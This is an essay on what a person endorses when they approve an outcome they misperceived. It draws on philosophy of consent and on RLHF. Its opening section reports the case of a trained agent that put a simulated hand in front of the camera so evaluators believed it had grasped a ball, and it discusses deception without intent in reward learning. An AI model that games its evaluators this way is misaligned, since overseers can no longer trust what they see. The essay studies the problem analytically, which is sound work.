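# What a person endorses when they approve an outcome they misperceived

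## The question and the three readings

People often approve things they have misunderstood. A patient signs for an operation with a mistaken idea of what the surgeon will remove, or a manager passes a report without noticing that its author invented half the figures. Approval here means accepting, permitting or favourably rating an outcome or an action. When the approver is mistaken about the outcome, the approval could apply to the outcome they had in mind, the outcome that occurred, or the procedure that produced the outcome and put it forward for decision. The answer affects what others may conclude about the person's wishes, what they may do next, and who is responsible for the result.

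### The robot hand

In June 2017, researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training software agents by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. One agent controlled a simulated robot hand and had to grasp a ball. Evaluators judged its behaviour from video. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, the agent put the hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Lang and Forré's *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) adds that the evaluators sometimes believed the hand had the ball, and so gave positive feedback to the wrong behaviour. The OpenAI and DeepMind researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

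The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that begins by acting more or less at random. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or says they can't be compared. A second program, the reward model, learns from these choices to score each moment of behaviour, so that the clips people preferred receive higher totals. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)), so equal totals give 50 per cent and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. The agent then practises by trial and error to collect as much predicted reward as it can, and people compare clips of its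 new behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do backflips this way from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Developers later used RLHF and its variants to train language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude.

Each comparison enters the training data as two clips and a choice, with no record of what the person thought the clips showed. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10 per cent chance that an evaluator answers at random, but the errors caused by the robot hand were not random. Evaluators who look at the same flat picture will tend to make the same mistake, and collecting more of their choices makes the reward model more confident without correcting the mistake. The option of declaring two clips incomparable does not help much either, since an evaluator who is sure they saw a grasp has no reason to use it.

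### Three readings and a fourth possibility

What, then, did an evaluator approve by choosing the clip of the hand in front of the ball?

On the *perceived-world reading*, an approval attaches to the outcome the approver believed they were approving. The evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball, so they approved a grasp and have not approved a hand that merely blocks the view. Lang and Forré propose treating feedback this way, so that a developer who knows the evaluator thought they saw a grasp can conclude that the evaluator likes grasping and reward real grasps from then on.

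The *actual-world reading* attaches the approval to the outcome that occurred, whatever the approver believed about it. On this reading, the evaluator approved a hand between the camera and the ball. This fits what the training did, though it sounds perverse as a description of anyone's state of mind. The reward model tied the favourable choice to the recorded behaviour, and the agent earned more predicted reward by repeating that behaviour. Ordinary speech often works the same way. Most people would say that a voter who confused two candidates with similar names still voted for the one whose box she ticked.

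On the *process reading*, the evaluator approved the procedure that produced the outcome and presented it for decision. In that procedure, people compare short clips from one camera and an agent trains on their choices, and one possible result is a hand in front of the ball. This reading is harder to apply to contractors than to researchers. In the main experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the evaluators were mostly contractors, who received a description of one or two sentences for each task and did not understand the algorithm.

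A fourth possibility is that the evaluator clicked to approve but, because of the mistake, endorsed nothing. Philosophers of consent have worked out two versions of this idea. John Kleinig holds that invalid consent is no more a kind of consent than an invalid vote is a kind of vote. Kent Hurtig, in *Consent and Normativity*, replies that invalid consent is more like an invalid argument, which is still an argument but has no force. An example from Neil Manson's *The Scope of Consent* helps to separate the two views. A forged ticket for *The Phantom of the Opera* admits nobody, but it is still not a forged ticket for *Chicago*, so it has content even though it has no effect. Likewise, a man who signs away his motorbike under threat of death has signed a form about a motorbike but has permitted nothing.

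Manson's ticket shows that what an approval was about and whether it had any effect are separate questions. If Kleinig is right, a serious enough mistake leaves no approval to interpret. If Hurtig is right, we can say both that the evaluator's approval was about a grasp and that the approval failed, which combines the perceived-world reading with the fourth possibility. When the act is one of consent, philosophers call the second question one of *validity*, meaning whether the act succeeds in permitting anything.

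The differences between the readings matter in practice once someone has to use the approval again. Suppose the laboratory has added its white lines and must decide how much to rely on the earlier judgements.

| | A later, real grasp | Another hand in front of the camera | The earlier judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived-world reading | Already approved | Not approved | Keep them, as approvals of grasping |
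| Actual-world reading | Not yet approved | Already approved | Keep them as they stand |
| Process reading | Approved if it comes through the same procedure | Approved on the same condition | They belong to the old procedure; the new one needs its own acceptance |
| Nothing endorsed | Not approved | Not approved | Discard them |

### Evidence, permission and responsibility

People use approvals for more than one purpose, and a reading that serves one purpose can fail at another. *The Idea of a "Standard View" of Informed Consent* (Beauchamp, 2017) discusses a proposal that lists seven functions of medical consent, including transparency, trust and satisfying regulators. Three purposes matter most when the approver is mistaken: giving evidence of what someone values, permitting an action, and shifting responsibility.

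Economists treat approval as evidence when they infer what is good for people from what they choose. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out the conditions that the philosopher Daniel Hausman places on this inference. The people choosing must have true beliefs about their alternatives, be competent judges of what is good for them, and aim at their own good. Someone who drinks from a glass without knowing that it contains arsenic fails the first condition, so her choice is not evidence that the drink is good for her. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue more generally that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them.

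The drinker's choice still has some value as evidence. An observer who knows that she thought the liquid was lemonade learns that she was willing to drink lemonade. The perceived-world reading looks natural for interpreting this evidence, but only if somebody knows what the approver believed. An observer who sees only the glass and the choice may conclude that she likes arsenic, and the reward model is in the same position.

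Permission works differently, because another person has to act on it. *Permissive consent* makes it permissible for another person to do what would otherwise wrong the consenter; Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes it as releasing people from duties. Its *scope* is the range of actions it permits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that people consent to an action under some description of it, and not automatically under every other true description. Philosophers call this opacity. But the consenter's own description cannot settle the scope alone. Manson imagines a patient who lets a clinician take blood without knowing that the syringe comes from Scotland. The patient never agreed to a Scottish syringe, but the clinician has done nothing wrong, because a person can permit an action that has a certain feature without having agreed to that feature. If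 consent permitted only actions whose every feature the consenter had in mind, it would permit no action, since nobody knows every truth about any action.

So a strict perceived-world rule would make permission useless, even if it helps someone gathering evidence. A strict actual-world rule would wrongly treat a householder who opens the door to a burglar dressed as a gas fitter as having permitted a burglar to enter. The process reading applies most clearly when people permit things in advance. For example, a donor to a biobank, which stores human samples for research, can permit studies that no scientist has yet designed. Manson adds that such consent is broad but not open, because it covers research but not selling the donor's data or passing them to the police.

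On responsibility, Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, distinguish authorising a treatment from merely going along with it. A patient may submit to a doctor's plan, as a child submits to a headteacher's punishment, without authorising it. A patient who authorises the plan permits the doctor to proceed and assumes some responsibility for what the doctor does. Depending on the circumstances, the patient shares responsibility for the consequences with the doctor or carries all of it, so long as the doctor is not negligent.

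It is harder to say which reading suits this job. Blame usually depends on what a person believed they were doing. In another of Manson's examples, a woman switches on her bedroom light, unaware that a terrorist has wired the switch to a bomb under a school. Her act is a killing, but she is not to blame for it. That favours looking at the world as the approver perceived it. Institutions, however, need to settle who is responsible for a result without having to establish what people believed, so they tend to look at procedure. Faden and Beauchamp call a consent *effective* when the person seeking it has followed the relevant institution's rules. In their example, nineteen-year-old Carol gives a kidney to her injured twin in a state where the age of consent for surgery is twenty-one. She understands exactly what she is doing and authorises the operation, but her consent is not effective. A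 patient may also sign in full accordance with the rules while understanding little. Effective consent is close to the process reading, although strictly it settles only when a consent counts, not what the consent is about.

A single approval can therefore serve one purpose without serving the others. The click on the robot clip may be good evidence that the evaluator wants balls grasped, but it would be a poor basis for letting the same agent handle glassware in a warehouse. If the agent broke something there, many people would hold the designers of the camera set-up responsible before they blamed the evaluator.

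### False belief, ignorance, deception and innocent mistake

An approver may have a false belief, like the evaluator who thinks the hand is holding the ball when it isn't. An approver may also be ignorant of a fact without believing anything false about it, like the patient who has never wondered where the syringe came from.

Deception and innocent mistake concern how the person came to misperceive the outcome. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Carson defines deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, as when a seller winds back a car's odometer and so makes the buyer think it is nearly new. In an innocent mistake, nobody intends the error. In one of Manson's examples, a co-owner, unaware that the other owner has already sold an item, gives a friend permission to use it, and the permission has no effect.

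The boundaries are not sharp. A person can deliberately keep someone ignorant without causing any false belief, and a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) lists as an open question whether deception must create false beliefs or may consist in keeping people from true ones. In an intermediate case from medical ethics, a doctor explains a treatment in obscure Latin only to impress, but foresees that the patient will not follow. The encyclopedia's entry on informed consent classes this as unintentional deceit and says that it violates the requirement to inform. Yet a patient can still give informed consent without knowing of a side effect that science has not discovered. The two cases differ in why the patient lacks knowledge of the treatment.

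The robot hand does not fit neatly anywhere in this scheme. OpenAI's post describes agents that "trick the evaluators", but Carson's definition requires an intention, and the training needed none. The agent repeated whatever raised its predicted reward, and blocking the camera's view raised it. Still, the error was not accidental in the way that one caused by a smudge on the lens would have been, because the training favoured behaviour for how it looked to the people watching. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a mathematical study of reward learning from partial observations, defines one form of deceptive behaviour without reference to intention, by how much it leads the evaluator to overestimate the result.

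## Philosophical arguments about what an approval is about

What a mistaken approval attaches to depends on what any approval is about. O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent*, classes consent as a *propositional attitude*, a state of mind directed at a statement that could be true or false. Believing that the shop is open and hoping that the bus is late are other examples. On this view, a patient consents first to a description of what the surgeon will do, rather than to the action itself.

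Propositional attitudes are *referentially opaque*, which means that replacing one true description of a thing with another can make a true report of the attitude false. Suppose Maria's dentist is also the captain of the local chess team, but Maria doesn't know it. If she sat next to her dentist on the bus, she sat next to the chess captain, because sitting next to someone doesn't depend on how one thinks of them. But she can believe that her dentist is on holiday without believing that the chess captain is on holiday. O'Neill argues that consent is opaque in the same way.

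O'Neill (2001) argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that consent to a proposal does not automatically extend to its logical implications, causal consequences or finer details. If someone consents to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean, she has not consented to receiving the bad news. At Alder Hey, an English hospital, some parents who had consented to the removal of tissue objected that they had never consented to the removal of organs. Organs consist of tissue, so "removing tissue" is a true description of removing an organ, but O'Neill thinks the parents' objection was logically sound.

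O'Neill concludes that people consent to rather little, so their consent can justify rather little. Longer forms would not help, because more detail can always be added to a description and patients eventually stop reading. Implied consent does not solve the problem either, because a patient may stay silent out of weariness or fear, or because he hasn't noticed what is happening. O'Neill proposes instead that doctors give patients a limited amount of accurate information, make it easy to ask for more, and let them withdraw where possible. A patient who then decides on limited information has judged for herself that it was enough. The argument starts from the description in the patient's mind, which favours the perceived-world reading, but the remedy concerns procedure. A patient who could have asked about a detail and chose not to has accepted a way of deciding, even if the detail was never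 part of what she agreed to.

### Alice and Robert Redford

People usually have several descriptions in mind when they approve something. If they had only one, opacity would settle the question in favour of the perceived-world reading. A case from a 1996 article by the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, quoted at length in Dougherty's *Deception and Consent*, shows the difficulty. Alice sleeps with a man she takes for the film star Robert Redford. In Dougherty's version, the man is Brian, who is impersonating Redford. Has Alice consented to sex with Brian?

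Hurd's answer depends on what Alice intended. If she intended to sleep with "that man", whatever his name or profession, her intention was *de re* (Latin for "about the thing"). She did what she intended, so she consented. If she intended to sleep with the Sundance Kid of the films, her intention was *de dicto* ("about what is said"), and she did not consent, because Brian is not the Sundance Kid. Hurd thinks most intentions are de dicto.

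Dougherty agrees that the exact content of Alice's intention matters but thinks Hurd has misapplied the Latin terms. In their standard use, a de dicto report describes how a person thinks of something, so she must have the concepts the report uses. A de re report only identifies what her attitude is about, however she thinks of it. Dougherty distinguishes four reports of whom Alice intends to have sex with.

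| Alice intends to have sex with | Kind of report | True of Alice if she wants only Redford? |
|---|---|---|
| That man, whoever he is | De dicto | No |
| The Sundance Kid of the films | De dicto | Yes |
| Brian, however she thinks of him | De re | Yes |
| The man in front of her | De dicto | Yes |

Both of Hurd's intentions are de dicto, because both describe how Alice is thinking. Only the report about Brian is de re. It is true because Alice is face to face with him, and it would be true even if he had told her his name was Robert. Yet if Alice wants only Redford, she has not validly consented, so a de re intention can't be enough for valid consent. Dougherty notes that people who have conscious sex are always acquainted with each other in this way, so a de re intention is present whether or not one deceives the other.

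Alice's intention about the man in front of her isn't enough for valid consent either. We have to attribute it to her to explain her physical movements, and it makes the de re report true. But she would have it whether she wanted this man, whoever he was, or wanted only Redford. So consenting to Brian under *some* description that fits him does not amount to validly consenting to him.

This counts against the actual-world reading. Alice did mean to sleep with the man who was there, but the same is true of anyone an impostor has fooled. The perceived-world reading does better but is incomplete. Alice believes that her partner is Redford, that he is in front of her, and perhaps that he is a non-smoker. The reading doesn't settle which of these beliefs must be true for her consent to cover the encounter, a question Dougherty calls difficult and substantive.

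### Agreeing and permitting

Neil Manson's case of the Scottish syringe shows the problem with requiring every belief to be true. Manson explains the case by distinguishing agreeing from permitting, both of which English speakers call consent. A person can't agree to a feature of a proposal without knowing, or having good reason to believe, that the proposal has that feature, so agreement is opaque in O'Neill's sense. Permitting, which makes an exception to someone else's duty, doesn't require that knowledge. A person can also agree without permitting, as when a man agrees to cut his neighbour's grass but doesn't permit the neighbour to cut his in return.

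Manson thinks we can't fully explain why the syringe's origin doesn't matter by saying that the patient would have made the same decision if she had known about it. He imagines a woman who consents to casual sex with a man who, unknown to her, takes it as the start of a relationship and then pesters her for weeks. She would have refused if she had known this, but her ignorance does not undo her consent.

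Manson's own explanation relies on background norms. Nobody may puncture another person's skin without consent, whereas anyone may use an object made in Scotland, so the patient only needs to have the puncture in mind. Her consent covers the actions that require it, that she has the power to permit, and that she intends to permit. It applies only to the people for whom she intends to make the exception.

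Manson holds that a man wrongs a woman if she has sex with him in a dark room believing he is her partner. She did not agree to sex with him, but the patient did not agree to a Scottish syringe either. The distinction between agreeing and permitting therefore can't explain on its own why the patient's permission covers the syringe while hers does not cover this man. The background norms have to explain it. Each person has a separate duty not to touch her, and she intended to make an exception only for her partner. Manson (2016), in *Permissive Consent*, describes a milder case of mistaken identity, in which a man poses as a woman's lover and asks to kiss her hand. She holds it out to him, but her gesture does not make the kiss permissible.

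Dougherty's analysis of Alice exposes a gap here, because the woman in the dark also intends to make an exception for the man beside her, whom she believes to be her partner. Manson's verdict requires giving "my partner" priority over "the man beside me", and a list of who owes her which duties doesn't justify that priority. The likely justification is the interest that the duties protect. A right to choose who touches one's body would be worth little if an intruder could get round it by keeping the lights off, and most people have no comparable interest in where a syringe comes from.

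A patient can make the syringe matter, however. Manson imagines one with a phobia of Scottish objects. If she tells the clinician not to use a Scottish syringe, the clinician must not use one, and must check first if unsure. The case is harder if she could easily have mentioned the phobia but didn't. Philosophers who think consent is a state of mind will say that the clinician wrongs her by using one, though perhaps blamelessly, while those who think consent requires a public act will say that the clinician does not wrong her. To support the second view, Manson compares her to a man who promises to help clean a car and silently adds that he will do so only if there is a total eclipse that day. Most of us would hold him to the promise he made aloud.

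### What fixes the scope of consent

The silent patient poses a problem for any theory on which the consenter's intentions alone fix the scope of consent. *The Permissive Intention Principle*, a chapter in Dougherty's 2021 book, sets out such a theory. Its main argument is that controlling whether we consent would have little value unless we also controlled what we consent to. To avoid talk of consenting "under a description", the chapter suggests describing an intention to permit something by how it divides possible interactions into those the person intends to permit and all the others. Alice's intention would put encounters with Redford in the first group and encounters with impostors in the second.

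This is the perceived-world reading applied to permission, and Dougherty ultimately rejects it because of cases in which people are mistaken. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, illustrates the objection with a host who lends a friend a summer house and tells the friend to bring the dog. The host gives permission with a golden retriever in mind, but the dog is a Labrador. Intuitively, the friend may still bring it, even if the host privately meant to exclude Labradors. Manson describes a similar case, in which a woman owns a vintage motorcycle that she believes doesn't run. She invites her boss to take it for a ride purely to win favour, and would refuse if she thought it ran. The motorcycle starts and the boss rides it, and Manson finds it hard to see how the boss has wronged her.

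In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) defend the mental view. They accept that a promise must be communicated to exist, but hold that consent is simply an attitude. A defender of this view can say that the boss rode the motorcycle without consent but was not to blame, given what the owner had said. Woodard thinks Dougherty should have considered a reply like this. She also doubts that intuitions about such contrived cases are precise enough to show whether consent was missing or something else was wrong.

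Liberto (2017), in *Intention and sexual consent*, uses rights to explain the scope of consent. People have intentions about sex that do not correspond to any right they hold, and they need not intend every feature of what they consent to. Chadha (2021), in *Conditional Consent*, explains the view with Liberto's example of Jo, who does not want to have sex with Casey while Casey is in pain from a headache. Jo has a right against Casey's having sex with Jo, because that is Jo's decision. But whether to have sex with a headache is Casey's decision, so Jo has no further right concerning the headache. Jo may refuse because of it, or stop on finding out about it. If Jo consents without knowing about it, however, Jo has no narrower right to hold back, so the consent covers what happens.

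A theory of coarse-grained rights explains the syringe easily, since nobody has a separate right against Scottish syringes. It also allows the actual-world reading to govern most features of an encounter, while the approver's beliefs matter only for features within her rights. But it is hard to decide which rights to list. A partner's identity surely belongs on the list and a headache probably doesn't, but people will disagree about his marital status. Liberto has since revised the underlying theory, and argues in *Green Light Ethics* that permissive consent does not waive rights at all. A waiver would remove the action from the person's domain of authority, which happens when she transfers property but not when she invites in a guest.

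Dougherty's own view in *The Scope of Consent*, the 2021 book that shares its title with Manson's article, is that scope depends on evidence about how to interpret the consent. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, gives the full principle. An action falls within the scope of a person's consent at a particular time if and only if three conditions hold:

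- She has given consent and has not withdrawn it.
- The reliable evidence available at that time sufficiently supports the interpretation that she means her consent to apply to the action.
- The evidence that the other person would have after making all the enquiries he ought to make sufficiently supports it too.

For Woodard, evidence is reliable when both people must reasonably accept that it bears on the interpretation. It can include conventions, the context and what the two know about each other. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how serious a misunderstanding would be. The principle rests on the idea that consent is meant to give the person who acts on it a justification they can cite to the consenter.

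The principle distinguishes the host's case from Alice's, although both have false beliefs about what they are accepting. An invitation to bring "your dog" ordinarily covers whatever dog the friend has. But Brian knows that Alice wants Redford, so he could not justify himself to her by citing her consent. The result for the man in the dark room depends on what he knew or should have checked. If he sincerely believed that he was with his own partner, we would have to ask what he would have learned by asking a question or turning on the light. On a theory based on intentions, neither his beliefs nor what he could have learned would matter, because the woman did not mean to permit him.

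Ichikawa objects that Dougherty treats evidence about consent as if it were part of consent. In one example, a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, and the doctor can't tell whether she understood. By Dougherty's principle, the doctor should conclude that she has not consented to a biopsy. If the doctor then learns enough about her English to tell that she did understand, her consent now covers the biopsy, even though she has done nothing in the meantime. Ichikawa prefers to say that she consented from the start, and that a doctor who proceeds without checking is careless but does not assault her. In another example, Jade, a trans woman, kisses Sam in a club after he has made it obvious that he wants her to. If Jade can't rule out that a stranger might object to kissing trans women, the principle places the kiss outside Sam's consent, even if Sam is happy about it.

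In a 2023 review of *The Scope of Consent*, Danielle Bromwich complains that the principle leaves too much to intuitions about what is reasonable and how much investigation is adequate. She also thinks Dougherty is too quick to dismiss the idea that consent needs *uptake*, meaning the other person has to grasp that he has been given permission. If a note giving someone permission to borrow a car slips behind a shelf before he reads it, he has no good reason to think he may drive the car.

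### Restricted consent and conditional consent

The limits on consent discussed so far restrict its scope. Chadha argues that people can also limit consent by making the act of consenting conditional. A patient who consents to a doctor inserting a medical instrument has restricted the scope of her consent. If the doctor has sex with her instead, he acts outside that scope, but she did consent to something. Aliyah, by contrast, makes the act of consenting conditional when she tells Beau on Monday that if he visits his mother on Wednesday, he may enter her apartment on Friday. If Beau doesn't make the visit, Aliyah has not consented to anything.

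In support, Chadha cites the philosopher Dorothy Edgington's work on conditional commands. A doctor tells a nurse, "If the patient is alive in the morning, change the bandages." If this were an order to make the whole "if" sentence true, the nurse could obey by killing the patient, because in standard logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. Edgington proposes that the doctor gives an order only if the patient is alive in the morning. Chadha suggests that consent can work the same way.

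Whether we need conditional consent depends on how finely we divide up rights. According to what Chadha calls the Conjunction Thesis, anyone who has a right against *p* also has a right against *p and q*, for any *q*. If so, Aliyah has one right against Beau's entering after visiting his mother and another against his entering without having visited her. She can waive the first and keep the second, and her condition only limits the scope of her consent. Liberto's theory implies that the thesis is false, since it gives Jo a right concerning sex with Casey but none concerning sex with Casey in pain. People who side with Liberto need conditional consent to explain how Aliyah can set terms about matters over which she has no rights. Chadha leaves open whether consent can be made conditional on anything at all. One doubtful example is a woman who consents to sex on condition that she reaches climax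 before her partner, since her partner could then commit a crime through lack of skill.

A condition on consent can be breached without deception. Chadha imagines that Amrit consents to sex with Bilal on condition that he wears a condom, and that it comes off without Bilal noticing. Bilal then acts without her consent because the condition she stated is no longer met, although he may not be culpable.

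Chadha sets deception aside, but the distinction also helps with Alice's case. If Alice restricted her consent to Redford, she approved the encounter she imagined, as the perceived-world reading implies. If she consented to the man in front of her on condition that he was Redford, the condition failed and she endorsed nothing. Brian lacks permission in both cases, but the difference would matter if the real Redford arrived later that evening. He might already have permission if Alice had restricted her consent to him, but he would have to ask if her consent had been conditional on Brian being Redford.

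### Permission and evidence of values

For permission, a limited version of the perceived-world reading works better than a strict perceived-world or actual-world rule. The approver's beliefs limit what she permits on matters that fall within her rights and on matters she has made important by stating them. She permits the action's other features whether or not she knows about them. Where her private beliefs conflict with what she has conveyed, as in the motorcycle case, what she conveyed should usually prevail, because other people have to act on it. The process reading has a supporting role, since asking questions and checking answers helps reveal what the approver means to permit.

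Treating an approval as evidence of values requires a different approach, because we need the approver's private beliefs to learn what she cares about. The friend may bring the Labrador to the summer house but shouldn't infer that the host likes Labradors. The boss may ride the motorcycle, but the owner's invitation is evidence only that she wanted to please her boss. The opacity that causes O'Neill trouble over permission is therefore an advantage when interpreting evidence. An approval is evidence of the approver's attitude to the outcome as she conceived it, not to features she hadn't noticed. The patient's consent to the blood test is no evidence of her attitude to Scottish syringes, and she may even have the phobia.

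The perceived-world reading is the right one for this purpose, but it leaves some uncertainty. Even if we know everything Alice believed about Brian, we can't tell from her choice which belief mattered to her. She may have wanted Redford himself, or just anyone who looked like him. To find out, we would need to know what she would do if she knew she had met a lookalike.

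## Philosophical arguments about when a false belief cancels an approval

Alice's mistake about Brian meant that he didn't have her permission, but the patient who knew nothing about the Scottish syringe had still permitted the blood test. Almost everyone who approves something is mistaken or ignorant about part of it, so a theory of approval has to include an account of which mistakes cancel an approval. Most of the philosophical work on this concerns lies told to obtain sex, though it often uses examples of other kinds of permission, such as agreeing to store a friend's belongings or to join a medical trial.

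Dougherty divides the theories into two groups. *Awareness-first* accounts start from what a person must know about an action to consent to it validly. *Duty-first* accounts start from what the person seeking consent must disclose and which kinds of deception he must avoid. On these accounts, the consent is invalid if he fails in any of those duties.

A case from Dougherty's *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), later called Antique Skis, shows how the accounts differ. Candace asks to store some old skis in Courtney's basement, and Courtney agrees, not knowing that they once belonged to Josef Stalin. She would have refused if she had known. In one version Candace knows all this and keeps quiet, and in the other neither woman knows. Courtney is equally ignorant in both, so on an awareness-first account she must have consented in both versions or in neither. A duty-first account allows that she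 consented only in the version where Candace hid nothing.

Awareness-first accounts can explain why duties of disclosure exist, because disclosure gives people the knowledge they need to consent. But the origin of a false belief does not matter in itself on these accounts, whereas many people think it matters whether a lie or an accident caused it. Duty-first accounts fit that intuition, but it is hard to say which duties count, because few people think every fib cancels consent. Dougherty notes that we could accept both kinds of account, since deception may undermine consent in more than one way.

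Awareness-first accounts, like the perceived-world reading, compare what the consenter had in mind with what happened. Duty-first accounts are the strongest philosophical form of the process reading because they give a reason for letting a procedure override someone's beliefs. On these accounts, if the other person has dealt fairly with the consenter, she bears the risk of her remaining mistakes, and he may rely on her agreement.

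### The Intentions Thesis

Dougherty (2013) argues against the common opinion that lying about one's job, hair colour or romantic intentions to get someone into bed is only a minor wrong. He reasons that sex without the other person's valid consent is seriously wrong, and that anyone who deceives another person into sex lacks that consent. He counts a lie as deceiving someone into sex only if it hides a *deal-breaker*, a feature of the encounter that makes the other person unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead. A man who pretends to like a stranger's umbrella to start a conversation does not deceive her into sex in this sense if his real opinion of the umbrella would make no difference to her later decision.

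Dougherty supports the second premise in several ways. The most ambitious argument runs as follows:

1. People have rights over their bodies and property, and by consenting they waive some of these rights for particular people and actions.
2. "The rights that we waive are the rights that we intend to waive." Dougherty calls this the *Intentions Thesis*.
3. Such intentions have limits, many of them implicit. Someone who intends to buy a puppy does not intend to buy a rabid one, even if rabies has never crossed her mind.
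4. Nobody intends to waive her rights for an encounter that has a feature she counts as a deal-breaker.
5. So if a lie hides a deal-breaker, the person deceived has not waived her rights, and the liar acts without valid consent.

Dougherty defends the Intentions Thesis with an early form of the 2021 book's argument about control. He also compares consent with promising, arguing that people promise only what they take themselves to be promising. This comparison helps less than it seems to, because most of us would hold Manson's car-cleaner to his promise despite his unspoken condition about an eclipse.

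Another of Dougherty's arguments doesn't depend on the thesis. Aisha has a friend who loathes Chihuahuas. She tells the friend that her dog is a Great Dane, borrows the key to the friend's flat and lets in a Chihuahua. The friend agreed to let in a dog, but not that one. Aisha would clearly lack consent if the friend had said "no Chihuahuas", and Dougherty argues that she also lacks it if she only knows that the friend dislikes them. Even if she isn't sure of the dislike and lies just in case, she can't reasonably claim the friend's consent, because she lied to keep any objection from getting in her way. This argument is more persuasive than the one from intentions. But Aisha lies in every version, so the case supports a duty-first account at least as well as an awareness-first one.

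Dougherty rejects limiting deal-breakers to features that are objectively important, such as who the other person is, because he thinks this would impose other people's views about good and bad reasons for having sex. In one example, Victoria, a hippie, wants to sleep only with people who love peace and animals. Chloe, a soldier who likes animals "only to eat or to hunt", poses as an animal-loving humanitarian and spends the night with her. Dougherty concludes that Victoria did not validly consent, however odd her criteria may seem to others. Conversely, a mistake about identity may not matter. Jiang, for example, is in bed with his boyfriend and another man and briefly confuses them, but his consent is still valid because he is willing to be with either.

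### The price of counting every deal-breaker

The Intentions Thesis implies that Courtney did not consent to storing Stalin's skis even if Candace also didn't know they were his. Dougherty accepts this and says that Candace has a full excuse, which we mistake for permission. The argument is that Courtney plainly doesn't consent when Candace hides the skis' history, and that consent depends only on Courtney's own attitudes or words. These are the same in both cases, so she doesn't consent when Candace is ignorant either. A defender of a duty-first account will deny that consent depends only on facts about the consenter, so the argument will persuade only those who already lean towards an awareness-first account.

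Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, agree with Dougherty that even a lie about something trivial can invalidate consent, but they reject his explanation. They first object that it would require too much checking. Someone who has good reason to suspect that consent is invalid must check. A doctor whose patient seems confused after a head injury, for example, must find out whether the patient can make decisions, even if this takes hours and a psychiatric evaluation. In another example, Owen and Riya are about to sleep together after a successful first date. Riya might refuse if she knew how Owen voted, what insults he used at school, or that he watches *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*. Each fact is unlikely to be a deal-breaker, but there are many of them. If there were a hundred, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being a deal-breaker, the chance of at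 least one deal-breaker would be about 63 per cent. Bromwich and Millum conclude that Dougherty's view would require the couple to spend at least an hour going through possible deal-breakers, or go home.

Dougherty's paper contains a partial answer. A man who will sleep only with people born under Pisces may have to say so himself, since nobody could be expected to ask. Sharing the work like this makes it less burdensome, but if he forgets to mention star signs, the Intentions Thesis still implies that his partner acted without his consent.

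Bromwich and Millum also argue that, on this view, some regretted decisions become violations of rights. Suppose Riya disapproves of adultery and asks Owen whether he is single. He admits that he is married, and she sleeps with him anyway. Afterwards she feels terrible, and she would never have agreed if she had known how bad she would feel. Dougherty requires that a consenter who was aware of any feature of the event would "still be happy to go along with it". Riya would not have been, so by this standard her consent seems invalid, even though Owen told her the truth.

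In the later handbook chapter that distinguishes the two kinds of account, Dougherty treats this "what if she had known" question as a flawed rule of thumb and looks instead to the consenter's actual attitudes. That helps with Riya, who was in fact willing to sleep with a married man, but it makes Antique Skis harder to explain unless Courtney already had some general objection to storing dictators' belongings. If she would have objected only on hearing about Stalin, it is hard to find a limit in her intention when she agreed.

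The same counterfactual test seems to let people make invalid consent valid after the event. Suppose Owen lied about being single, but when Riya discovers the lie, she finds to her surprise that she doesn't mind and would agree knowing what she knows now. By the test, her earlier consent changes from invalid to valid, which Bromwich and Millum think few philosophers would accept. Riya can forgive Owen or give him permission next time, but neither gives him the permission he lacked on the first night.

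### Disclosure and control

Bromwich and Millum distinguish two requirements that they think Dougherty conflates. The *understanding requirement* sets out what the consenter must understand, and the *disclosure requirement* sets out what the other person must tell her. In their theory, a lie invalidates consent by violating the disclosure requirement. This happens when the liar hides a fact that would change her decision and has reason to think it would, because he thereby takes control of a decision that belongs to her.

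Bromwich and Millum compare deception with coercion. Yadira wants fifty dollars from Dashawn. She could threaten to post intimate pictures of him online, or she could exploit his concern about refugees by pretending to collect for a charity. She has no right to do either, and Bromwich and Millum argue that she controls his decision as surely with the lie as with the threat. Silence can have the same effect in some settings. If a doctor lists a drug's side effects but leaves out a serious one, the patient will reasonably take the list to be complete.

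This theory handles the awkward cases well. In the innocent version of Antique Skis, Candace knows no more than Courtney, so she can't use the information to control her. Owen and Riya don't need to interview each other, as long as neither manipulates the other. Riya's guilt doesn't invalidate a decision she made knowing the facts, and a change of heart can't make a past decision less controlled.

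Bromwich and Millum's account of deception is less informative about serious mistakes that nobody exploits. Suppose that the man in the dark room believes he is with his own partner, and the woman beside him believes she is with hers. Neither controls the other's decision, yet it would be strange to say that both consented. The understanding requirement has to explain why they didn't, and Bromwich and Millum leave open how much understanding it demands. Their account of deception is duty-first, but a complete theory of consent would also need an awareness-first component.

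### Weak deal-breakers and acceptable lies

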